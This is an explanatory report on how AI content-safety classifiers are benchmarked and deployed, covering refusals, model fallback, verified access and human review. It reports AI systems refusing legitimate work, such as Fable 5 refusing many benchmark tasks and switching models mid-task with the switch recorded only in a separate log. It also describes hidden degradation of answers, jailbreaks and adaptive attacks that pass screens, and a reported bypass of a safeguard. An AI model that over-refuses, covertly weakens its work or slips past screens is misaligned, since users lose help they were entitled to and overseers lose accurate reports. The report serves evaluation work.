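In June 2026, Artificial Analysis tested all three sets on guard models from Alibaba, Meta, NVIDIA, IBM, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, as well as OpenAI's free moderation tool and both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard. As an exploratory comparison, Artificial Analysis also tested two general-purpose gpt-oss models with only a short instruction to act as classifiers. NVIDIA, a partner in the project, made several of the models tested. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published the prompts it used.

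Each screen classified 7,232 requests: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. The test did not measure how well the screens judge answers. The headline score is the unweighted average of the F1 scores on the three sets, which keeps ToxicChat from dominating but gives each XSTest request about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat request.

Artificial Analysis presents its scores in charts, but other sources give exact figures for several of the same models. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) measured recall and specificity using 935 harmful prompts, many of them jailbreaks, and 510 harmless ones.

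| Model | F1, ToxicChat | F1, WildGuardTest | Recall, Young's test | Specificity, Young's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.69 strict, 0.83 loose | 0.89 strict, 0.86 loose | 82% | 91% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 | 78% | 92% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 0.69 | 0.54 | 32% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.76 | 22% | 97% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.73 | Not tested | Not tested |
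| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (NVIDIA) | Not reported | Not reported | 45% | 90% |

No model scores highest on every test set. ShieldGemma beats both Llama Guard models by more than 15 points on ToxicChat but loses to them by about 20 on WildGuardTest, so its rank depends on which sets the testers include. WildGuard scores high on WildGuardTest partly because Rao and colleagues built its training data in the same way as the test. The NVIDIA model's scores are low partly because Young counted a response as wrong if the software couldn't read a verdict in it. In 13.6% of its responses, the model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

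Artificial Analysis also measured latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the full verdict. It sent 450 requests to each screen, one at a time. It had to reach OpenAI's tool over the internet but ran the other models on its own servers, so that tool's times aren't strictly comparable. Sending one request at a time doesn't show how a screen performs when thousands of users write at once, which matters more to a large company.

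### Specialised policies

General test sets contain little about insider trading or unfair hiring. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) cover such subjects in *GuardSet-X*. They collected more than 150 policies from regulators, companies and professional bodies in eight fields and extracted over 1,000 rules. For each rule, they used language models to write texts that broke it and matching texts on the same topic that complied. The resulting set has more than 100,000 texts, about half of them harmful. They tested 19 screens on it, and the next table gives F1 for four of these in five areas.

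| Screen | Messaging | Finance | Education | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

OpenAI's tool does very poorly on this test, partly because much of the test covers harms it wasn't designed to detect. Its 13 categories don't include academic dishonesty or insecure code, so it isn't meant to flag requests for help with either. The table is therefore better evidence of which harms the tool covers than of how well it detects them. A university that relied on the tool to detect cheating would get almost nothing from it, however well it recognises threats.

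Kang and colleagues also conclude that smaller guard models sometimes beat larger ones, because the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 0.49 and the eight-billion version 0.42. But when half the texts are harmful, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.50, and flagging everything gives 0.67. The small model's F1 stayed between 0.46 and 0.52 in every area, as expected from guessing. The larger model's ranged from 0.14 on code generation to 0.82 on cybersecurity, so it had learned to tell harmful texts from harmless ones in some areas.

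### Language, location and version

A company that tests its product in English from one country may not know what users elsewhere experience. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent sensitive statements and questions to 15 language models from 2025 or earlier. They used 13 languages, connected from 12 countries and collected more than 700,000 replies. The results are based on these replies, so they reflect both the models' training and any separate screens.

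The researchers counted both outright refusals and "soft moderation", which includes evasive answers, heavy disclaimers and changes of subject. By this measure, the models moderated 33.8% of replies in Zulu, 27.6% in German and 22.4% in Portuguese. The differences between languages are probably real, but the rates depend heavily on which model labels the replies. The researchers' own classifier labeled 54% of replies as soft moderation, while two general language models labeled about 16% that way. The classifier also counted replies that only disagreed with a hateful statement, which few people would call blocking.

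The effect of location is harder to assess because not every model was available everywhere. Connections from Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0% against an average of 29.8%, but the difference could come from the mix of models. Only three of the eight online models were available there. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest overall rate of any model in the study, but not OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had the lowest. Comparisons within a single model are more convincing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated statements about German politics more than 50% of the time for connections from India, about 35% for those from Germany and about 29% for those from Brazil.

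Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. DeepSeek V3 gave softly moderated replies 26.8% of the time through the company's online service and 23.2% when the researchers ran it on their own server. (The paper's abstract and conclusion state the opposite, but its detailed results indicate more moderation online.) On statements about religion in China, the online service moderated 41% and the local copy about 24%. An extra screen on the online service would explain this, though the study can't confirm that one exists. Either way, a test of the downloadable model doesn't show what users of the service will encounter.

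### Why a good score may not carry over

*Harmful requests are rarer in service than in test sets.* *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a family of guard models from Astroware AI, reports an average F1 of 0.91 for the smaller model across seven public test sets, higher than any other company's guard model in the comparison. That model misses 9.5% of harmful requests and flags 4.3% of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand were harmful, as in the earlier example, only about 2% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate on everyday questions may well be lower, since test sets contain many harmless prompts chosen to be difficult, but it would have to be dozens of times lower for most flags to be correct.

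*Human labellers disagreed about what was harmful.* The three people who labelled WildGuardTest reached a kappa of 0.55 on whether a request was harmful and 0.50 on whether an answer was. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree completely. Rao and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote and rechecked labels that conflicted with GPT-4's verdict, but many borderline items must remain.

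*HaloGuard 1.0* reviewed 1,420 of its guard model's apparent errors on public tests and attributed 51.5% of them to wrong labels. The review used the developers' own rules and covered only the failures. Some of the model's apparent successes may also rest on wrong labels, and reviewing those could only have lowered its score. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the model is better than its test results, but it is another reason not to read much into small gaps between guard models' scores.

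ToxicChat labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately, but testers often merge the two into a single verdict. An audit in *CourtGuard* (2026) found that this creates disagreements, especially when a user attempts a jailbreak and the chatbot refuses. Whether that exchange is unsafe depends on whether the policy concerns the request or the answer. The audit also found many borderline sexual messages that would be classified differently under different policies. To address such disagreements, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels 32,460 items from nine sets under one policy, including nearly 5,000 from ToxicChat, using several language models and human reviewers to settle disputes. This makes the sets more consistent, but a company with a different policy would still disagree with some labels.

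*The developers may have trained on the test.* *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case. A detector with 184 million parameters had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts published after the detector's release. Its developers designed it to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, so the second set may also have tested a different task.

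Test results can be misleading when a model's training data contains questions similar to the test's, as well as when it contains direct copies. Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's ten kinds of question, and HaloGuard's training data includes almost 21,000 records based on XSTest. Both models were therefore trained on XSTest's type of question, even if their training data contained none of the exact questions that a tester uses.

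Young compared nine guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and every other model's fell too. But the two groups had very different mixes. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, so a model that rarely flags anything would score much better on the public group. Young's figures make it possible to estimate recall alone, assuming that each model did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on the others:

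| Model | Fall in accuracy | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 57 points | about 91% | about 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 26 points | about 22% | about 19% |

Qwen3Guard was much worse at finding harm in the new prompts than in the public ones. Llama Guard 3 was hardly worse, and nearly all of its fall in accuracy came from the change in the mix of prompts. Qwen3Guard's fall doesn't prove that it had seen the public prompts in training, because the new ones also differed in kind. Young acknowledges that the model may have memorised prompts, may recognise only a narrow range of harms, or may have faced a harder test.

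Most tests use single, short messages. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that four external safeguards had detection rates at least 25 percentage points lower when harmful text appeared within longer harmless material.

Conversations are sometimes easier to screen than single messages. Of the 14 screens that Kang and colleagues compared, 13 had a higher F1 on conversations than on single messages in cybersecurity, and 12 did in code generation. The later messages probably gave the screens more evidence of what the user wanted. But language models had written each of those conversations to show a user breaking one rule. Google DeepMind's rolling attention probe, by contrast, did much worse on conversations that became harmful over several turns than on short harmful prompts.

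Agents create another problem because they act while the screen is still gathering evidence. A score for whole sessions counts a late flag as a success, even though more than a quarter of the harmful sessions in Alfano and colleagues' test were flagged late. Artificial Analysis lists conversations and tool use among the things future comparisons should cover.

Screens score much worse on requests worded as jailbreaks, even when the jailbreaks are not adapted to the screen. Llama Guard 2 had an F1 of 0.86 on WildGuardTest's plain requests and 0.46 on its jailbreaks. Kang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, using software that improves an attack with feedback from a model. They started with harmful texts that all five of the strongest screens had flagged. After the attacks, WildGuard passed 19.8% of them as safe and IBM's Granite Guardian 5B passed 92.8%. Granite Guardian had been among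 the best screens in the ordinary test, so its good score there did not show that it could resist attack. A company can learn how well its screen resists attack only by paying people to attack its own system, and must do so again when it changes the screen.

### Missing too much and blocking too much

Published tests of general-purpose guard models support the complaint from people worried about misuse, that screens miss too much, more strongly than the complaint from users with legitimate questions that screens block too much. On the social media texts in GuardSet-X, the 19 screens had an average precision of 0.70 and an average recall of 0.48, so they missed about half of the harmful texts. In Young's test, Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of harmless prompts but missed 78% of harmful ones.

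The evidence of over-blocking is strongest in narrower areas, such as biology questions to Fable 5 at its launch. An overall false positive rate can hide such cases. If biologists send 1% of a chatbot's requests and the screen blocks all of them, the product is useless to biologists, but the rate rises by only one percentage point.

Both complaints can be true of the same product. Rao and colleagues attached several screens to a language model with little protection of its own, then sent it 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and 250 harmless prompts written in the same style.

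| Screen | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| NVIDIA's Aegis guard, permissive version | 32.7% | 3.6% |
| NVIDIA's Aegis guard, defensive version | 12.4% | 16.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.4% |

With the defensive version of NVIDIA's guard, about one in eight harmful requests succeeded and the system refused about one in six harmless ones. The permissive version refused far fewer harmless requests, but almost a third of the harmful ones succeeded. WildGuard did much better on both counts, so the trade-off between the two kinds of error came from the limits of NVIDIA's classifier and was not inherent in the task. The size of WildGuard's lead is less certain, because Rao and colleagues had trained it on prompts made by the same method as the test prompts.

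### A badly placed threshold or a weak classifier

A company that hears both complaints can't learn from a single pair of error rates whether to move the threshold or replace the classifier. Suppose a classifier gives every harmful request a score of 0.4 and every harmless one 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5 it catches nothing and has an F1 of zero, but with a threshold of 0.3 it makes no mistakes. *GuardNet* therefore tests a range of thresholds, reports the best F1 and adds the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones. A high AUC with poor results suggests that the threshold is wrong, while a low AUC means that no threshold will work well. The company should still choose the threshold on one sample and measure the errors on another, because the best F1 on a test is found using that test's labels.

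ToxicChat gives a real example of both faults. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the toxic messages, although 91% of its flags were correct. That threshold was much too high for this traffic. Lin and colleagues used a cutoff of about 0.04 to skip messages, and 47 of the 48 toxic messages in their trial scored above it. But 39% of messages in the first part of the main collection also scored above 0.04, and only about 7% were toxic. Lowering the threshold that far would therefore have fixed the misses but flagged roughly a third of the harmless messages.

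Sometimes a classifier looks weak only because it uses the same threshold for everything. In this invented example, a company flags any request that scores 0.5 or more:

| Subject | Scores of harmful requests | Scores of harmless requests | Result at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.00 to 0.20 | Misses every harmful request |
| Biology | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.55 to 0.70 | Flags every harmless request |

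No single threshold works for both subjects. A threshold low enough to catch the fraud would also flag every biology question, so the classifier would look weak in a test on the combined requests. With a threshold of 0.25 for fraud and 0.80 for biology, the same classifier makes no errors. HaloGuard sets a separate threshold for each label for this reason. A company should therefore measure AUC, and recall at an acceptable false positive rate, for each subject and language as well as overall.

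*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes false flags on requests close to a forbidden subject, such as a question about treating a chemical burn, from false flags on ordinary requests that resemble nothing harmful. If most errors are of the first kind, the company can test the classifier on matched pairs like those Schwarz used. A classifier that ranks those pairs no better than chance needs different training data, and changing the threshold won't help. Some of the errors may be disputes about the policy, however, so a second group of people should relabel a sample before the company draws that conclusion.

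Outsiders often can't make these measurements. Kang and colleagues left out score-based measures because several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, don't provide suitable scores. Someone testing such a service can count its misses and false alarms but can't tell how many a different threshold would have prevented.

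## What happens when a request is flagged

The company's response to a flag determines how much harm a false flag does and how much protection a correct one gives. The company may refuse, give part of the answer, stop an answer partway, hand the request to a weaker model or apply stricter rules to that user. In June 2026, Anthropic also launched a safeguard that made some answers worse without telling the user, but it reversed the decision within days.

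| Response | What a harmless user loses | What it keeps from a harmful user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The whole answer | Any help with that request |
| Partial answer | The risky detail, even if the user needs it | The risky detail, but not the background |
| Stop in mid-answer | The rest of the answer, and often the use of the first part | Whatever would have followed |
| Fallback | The better model's skill | Help that only the better model can give |
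| Stricter setting | Answers to dual-use questions that other users get | The same answers, in later requests too |
| Silent degradation | Quality, and the chance to notice and go elsewhere | Good help, and any sign that a safeguard stepped in |

### Partial answers and interruptions

Suppose a farmer asks how to make an explosive to clear a tree stump. A refusal would give the farmer no help. A partial answer could omit the recipe but explain how to grind out the stump or hire a licensed contractor. OpenAI trains its models to write answers like this that stay within its policy, and calls them safe completions. The main model has to write them because a classifier can block an answer but can't rewrite it.

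OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model's answers and actions stay within the policy. A refusal also counts as staying within the policy, so OpenAI separately measures how often the model refuses harmless requests. In biology tests without the separate screens, Astra responded safely to 97.0% of dual-use prompts, up from 91.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 2.2% of harmless prompts, twice Sol's rate.

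SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar tradeoff when it tested the models with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%, but it allowed 95.3% of benign ones, down from 99%. SecureBio also counted an answer as a refusal if it avoided the substance of the question. A partial answer may be no more useful than a refusal to a user who needs the missing part.

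Stopping a model mid-answer is more disruptive than refusing before it starts. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard the incomplete answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when the company introduced these stops in 2025, developers received the cut-off text with a refusal code and no explanation for the user. They also had to remove or change the refused turn, or the refusals would continue.

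For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI's system pauses Astra's answer if probes on the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A second check then examines the answer, which either resumes or ends. A false alarm delays the user only briefly, but interrupting an agent, a model that carries out a task with software tools, can be more disruptive because it may leave a job half done. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

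### Fallback in Claude Fable models

Anthropic prefers fallback to refusal in most of the areas where it restricts its Fable models, on the grounds that an answer from a good but weaker model is much better than none. This makes sense only if the weaker model can't give the dangerous help. As of December 2026, Anthropic treats flagged requests to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as follows:

| Subject | Examples | Model that takes over | Charge if the block comes before any output |
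|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Exploits, malware, attack tools | Opus 4.8 | No |
| Biology and chemistry | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Development of frontier language models | Large-scale training infrastructure, AI chip design | Opus 5 | Yes |
| Extraction of the model's reasoning | Requests to reproduce its private reasoning | None | Yes |

The choice of substitute depends on what each model can do. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged biology requests go from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable at the long research projects that worry the company most. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go straight to Opus 4.8, because Opus 5's own safeguards would send the riskier ones there anyway. The substitute can also block a request, in which case the user has to reword it.

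When a request for the model's reasoning is flagged, no substitute model answers it, because Anthropic wants to stop competitors from training their own models on that reasoning, a practice called distillation. At Fable 5's launch, flagged distillation attempts still went to Opus 4.8. Users can ask Claude to explain an answer, but some harmless software triggers the block. For example, the developer of a maths tutor might ask for each answer in a fixed format with a field called "reasoning". Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation instead.

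The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a document like the pharmacology student's handout can cause more than one fallback. It stays in the conversation, so the classifiers will check it again if the student switches back to Fable. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying.

In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user changes it back. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

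Developers whose software calls Claude through its API get no fallback unless they set it up. By default, they receive a refusal with a short explanation and a code for the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that Claude can also refuse a request on its own judgment, and that the code shows when a classifier was responsible and which one.

A developer can list up to three substitute models or let Anthropic choose one. After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation directly to the substitute for about an hour, so the developer doesn't pay for an attempt that would probably fail again. If the substitute is overloaded, the request remains refused.

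### How often fallback happens and who pays

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it estimated that the safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They triggered far more often for people in the affected fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The system labelled science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. It recorded the switch only in a separate log, so an evaluator who overlooked the log could have credited Fable with Opus's work.

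The launch estimate is also out of date. On June 12 the US government put export controls on the model after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. It restored access on July 1 with an additional classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The August update to the biology classifier then reduced the number of fallbacks.

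Some users pay for requests that Fable never answers. Suppose a developer sends Fable 5.2 a 50,000-token document. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The developer pays $0.40 if a biology classifier blocks the request before the answer starts, but nothing if a cybersecurity classifier blocks it then. If any classifier stops the answer after 1,000 tokens, the developer pays $0.44. The substitute's answer costs extra, although Anthropic gives a credit for processing the conversation again.

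Anthropic charges for early blocks to make large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive. It charges only in areas where it measures the fewest false positives, but its definition of a false positive excludes flags on dual-use biology requests. If it uses the same definition to decide where to charge, a toxicologist who asks a legitimate dual-use question pays for the block, and the block isn't counted as an error.

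### The dispute over hidden safeguards

Fable 5's restriction on developing frontier language models originally worked differently from its other restrictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model said at first that users would not be able to see these safeguards. Fable would still answer, but less effectively, through methods such as changing the prompt, altering the model's activations and adjusting a small number of its parameters. The restricted work included building systems for training very large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic feared that Fable would speed up competitors who might not have adequate safeguards.

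The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy. Goldman (2026) quotes several of them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects involve AI.

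Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made the most detailed case in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He accepted that Anthropic had the right to openly restrict biology and cybersecurity requests, even if the filters frustrated people. But he said he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and he asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI research as well.

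*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces a statement in which the company's ClaudeDevs account explained why the safeguards had been hidden. The account argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can cover a narrower set of requests, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that this would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

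Secrecy does make probing harder, because users who receive a mediocre answer instead of a visible block may not know that there is anything to get around, so they have less reason to change the request and try again. But it also makes each false positive more harmful. An engineer who unknowingly receives weakened code may spend days looking for the fault, or build on it, when a notice would have let them use another model or report the mistake. Users can't report errors they don't know about, so Anthropic would also have had less evidence that its safeguards were as narrow as it believed.

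The damage extends beyond the 0.03%. Once users know that a model may hold back without notice, they can't easily rule out that a poor answer in a related field was deliberate. Tests of the model also become harder to interpret. One developer who replied to the announcement said that silent changes had made it impossible to measure how well the model performed in his work.

Making the safeguard visible settled the complaint about secrecy but not the one about who may use the model for AI research. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power. Willison (2026), a software developer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that Anthropic had legitimate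 reasons for the restriction and had been wrong only to hide it. Lambert credited the company for acting quickly but said this didn't fully repair the trust it had broken.

Fable models still fall back for a narrow set of these tasks, and Anthropic has since added similar classifiers to Opus 5.5.

### Stricter settings for particular users

A company can also change how a model treats a particular user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, more cautious boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. In cybersecurity, this setting rules out most of the dual-use help that Astra normally gives. OpenAI has also widened the context its monitoring systems read for high-risk users.

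OpenAI judges an account by its behaviour over time. Repeated attempts to link software exploits together, or repeated requests for practical help with restricted biology, can count against a user. OpenAI may then apply the stricter setting, invite the user to apply for verified access or, in more serious cases, suspend or ban them.

This approach lets most users keep a more permissive model, but it can affect specialists most. A security consultant may ask about exploits every day for work, and that pattern can look like a persistent attempt at an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that decisions about whole accounts are imprecise in dual-use fields. If the consultant doesn't know about the setting, it works much like a hidden safeguard, although the consultant can still recognise a refusal.

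Many people may use Astra through another company's app, which could have a single account with OpenAI. The app's developer can attach an identifier to each user's requests so that OpenAI can avoid restricting all of them for one person's behaviour. If one of a tutoring service's 10,000 students keeps asking for malware, OpenAI could then restrict that student while the service keeps running for the rest.

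OpenAI also applies tighter limits to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. These limits cover subjects such as sexual content, eating disorders and dangerous challenges, and Astra won't engage in romantic roleplay with these users. A wrong prediction would apply the limits to an adult or fail to apply them to a teenager.

OpenAI also has a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from different conversations. Suppose a user writes on Monday about being furious with a former manager, and on Thursday asks when an office car park is quietest. Neither message would justify much concern on its own, but with safety context Astra could take Monday's message into account when interpreting Thursday's question.

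OpenAI tested Astra with and without this safeguard on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It reports that Astra did significantly better with the safeguard on all of these tests. The scenarios were deliberately hard, so the results don't show how often the system would misread an ordinary user. A crime novelist's research could leave much the same signals as the angry employee's messages and affect how the model answers a later question unrelated to the novel.

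### Verified access for professionals

Stricter settings use evidence that a person may be dangerous. Verification programmes look for evidence that a person has a good reason to ask.

Anthropic has two verification programmes. The Cyber Verification Program is for security work with a legitimate defensive purpose, and successful applicants can use advanced cybersecurity capabilities on Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models. The programme doesn't include Fable, so a security team that wants a model of that class has to apply for Mythos, Fable's less restricted counterpart. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives organisations that do legitimate life-sciences research access to models with more permissive biology safeguards for their internal research and development.

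OpenAI gives security professionals a level of access called Daybreak Blue through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, while individuals verify their identity and request access. Each person must also turn on stronger account security, because anyone who takes over an approved account gets its privileges.

Astra will do much more with Daybreak Blue than with standard access. When OpenAI asked it to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, in which defenders attack a system with its owner's permission, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

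The ordinary safeguards block a lot of defensive work, which is why the figures for standard access are low. A company that can't demonstrate a flaw may struggle to decide which of a hundred reported problems to fix first.

OpenAI continues to monitor approved users of Astra and blocks their requests for the highest-risk kinds of help. This is stricter than the policy Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described in June 2026, under which OpenAI gave vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models. On a separate test of more arbitrary cybersecurity requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

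OpenAI lets approved organisations get help with some dual-use biology laboratory work that the ordinary safeguards block, such as finding out why an experiment with a respiratory virus failed. Before approving an organisation, OpenAI checks the institution and its intended use of the model.

These checks favour people with an established employer. A retired virologist who advises small clinics may have neither the institution nor the research programme that a university virologist can cite. OpenAI's option for individuals should help independent security researchers, but the company is opening that access in phases. It is also restricting access in places it considers high-risk, where a hospital may need to find the flaws in its network as urgently as one anywhere else. Neither of Anthropic's two programmes covers the field of academics whose work on training methods triggers Fable's restriction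 on frontier AI development.

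## Human reviewers, account penalties and reports to authorities

Software can refuse a request or switch models without anyone at the company knowing. Closing an account or reporting a user to the police is more serious, and at OpenAI, trained staff examine the case first. They can weigh more context than most automated screens do. But they can read only a tiny share of what users write, and a wrong decision can harm someone much more than a blocked answer would.

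### What reviewers do

People label the examples that classifiers learn from, but in daily operation they mainly review what automated systems flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for violence. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag an account or a conversation. A reviewer then examines the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the policy, or pass the case on for closer review.

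Suppose a user asks how long the police take to reach a particular shopping centre. A screen that reads only this request has little evidence of the user's purpose. A reviewer who reads the user's earlier messages might find that he runs security there and spent the morning on an evacuation plan, or that he spent the morning writing about his ex-wife, who works in one of the shops.

Human reviewers can correct false flags but rarely discover harmful requests that classifiers missed, because they mostly see content that has already been flagged. For child safety, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it.

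OpenAI says that its reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information. It doesn't say how many reviewers it has, how long they spend on a case or how often two of them reach the same verdict. The agreement rates in the labelling projects described earlier are only a rough guide to how often reviewers agree, because reviewers have more context than those annotators had but also get more of the difficult cases.

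Investigators who see large numbers of traumatic images face mental health risks, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. A classifier that sends them fewer images therefore both protects them and saves time.

### Why people can read so little

Some violations are rare. Anthropic analysed 250,000 Claude conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, or one in 50,000. If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

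Suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each conversation and reads for six hours a day, so she reads 180 conversations a day. If she chose them at random, she would need an average of about 278 working days, more than a year's work, to find one violation. The next table applies the same violation rate to a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day. Both screens have a recall of 95%.

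| | No screen | Screen with a 1% false positive rate | Screen with a 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations to read each day | 10,000,000 | about 100,200 | about 5,190 |
| Reviewers needed | about 55,600 | 557 | 29 |
| Violations among them | 200 | 190 | 190 |
| Share of reading that finds a violation | 0.002% | 0.19% | 3.7% |

Only the review load in the last column looks manageable, and that column covers a single part of the policy. Even there, reviewers would dismiss more than 96 of every 100 flags, and a reviewer who has just dismissed fifty in a row may be too quick to dismiss the next.

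### From a warning to a ban

Anthropic reserves the right to warn users it suspects of breaking its policy, to slow or limit their use, and to suspend or end their access. OpenAI has published more about the order in which its penalties come, at least for two kinds of misuse:

| | Seeking child sexual abuse material | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Early response | Warning, removal of the conversation and a 24-hour pause | End of the chat |
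| If it continues | Longer restrictions | Temporary pause of the account |
| Ban | Permanent closure of the account | Closure of the account and the user's other accounts |
| Report | NCMEC or other authorities | Police, if the risk seems imminent and credible |

If reviewers find a serious enough offence, OpenAI aims to ban the user immediately, without going through every step. It then tries to stop that person from opening new accounts. Banned users can appeal.

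The child-safety column mostly describes measures that OpenAI announced on November 16, 2026. To find images that hash matching misses, the company released a classifier that scores unfamiliar images to guide reviewers. It has a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find the 100, so reviewers would see 420 harmless images instead of 900. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 10% to 19%, consistent with OpenAI's statement that a flag is about twice as likely to be right.

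Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results that measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, a measure of recall for one kind of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but the rest weren't necessarily false flags, since a company may have reasons not to ban someone.

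The classifier detects abuse much less reliably for some children than for others. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, its main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black in OpenAI's tests, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed these images at 2.5 to 4 times the rate. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish such figures.

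OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations it approves. They must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, a nonprofit that OpenAI helped to found, supplies a free tool for both tasks. The requirement makes sense because the classifier can flag images by mistake, and the images it flags correctly involve a crime.

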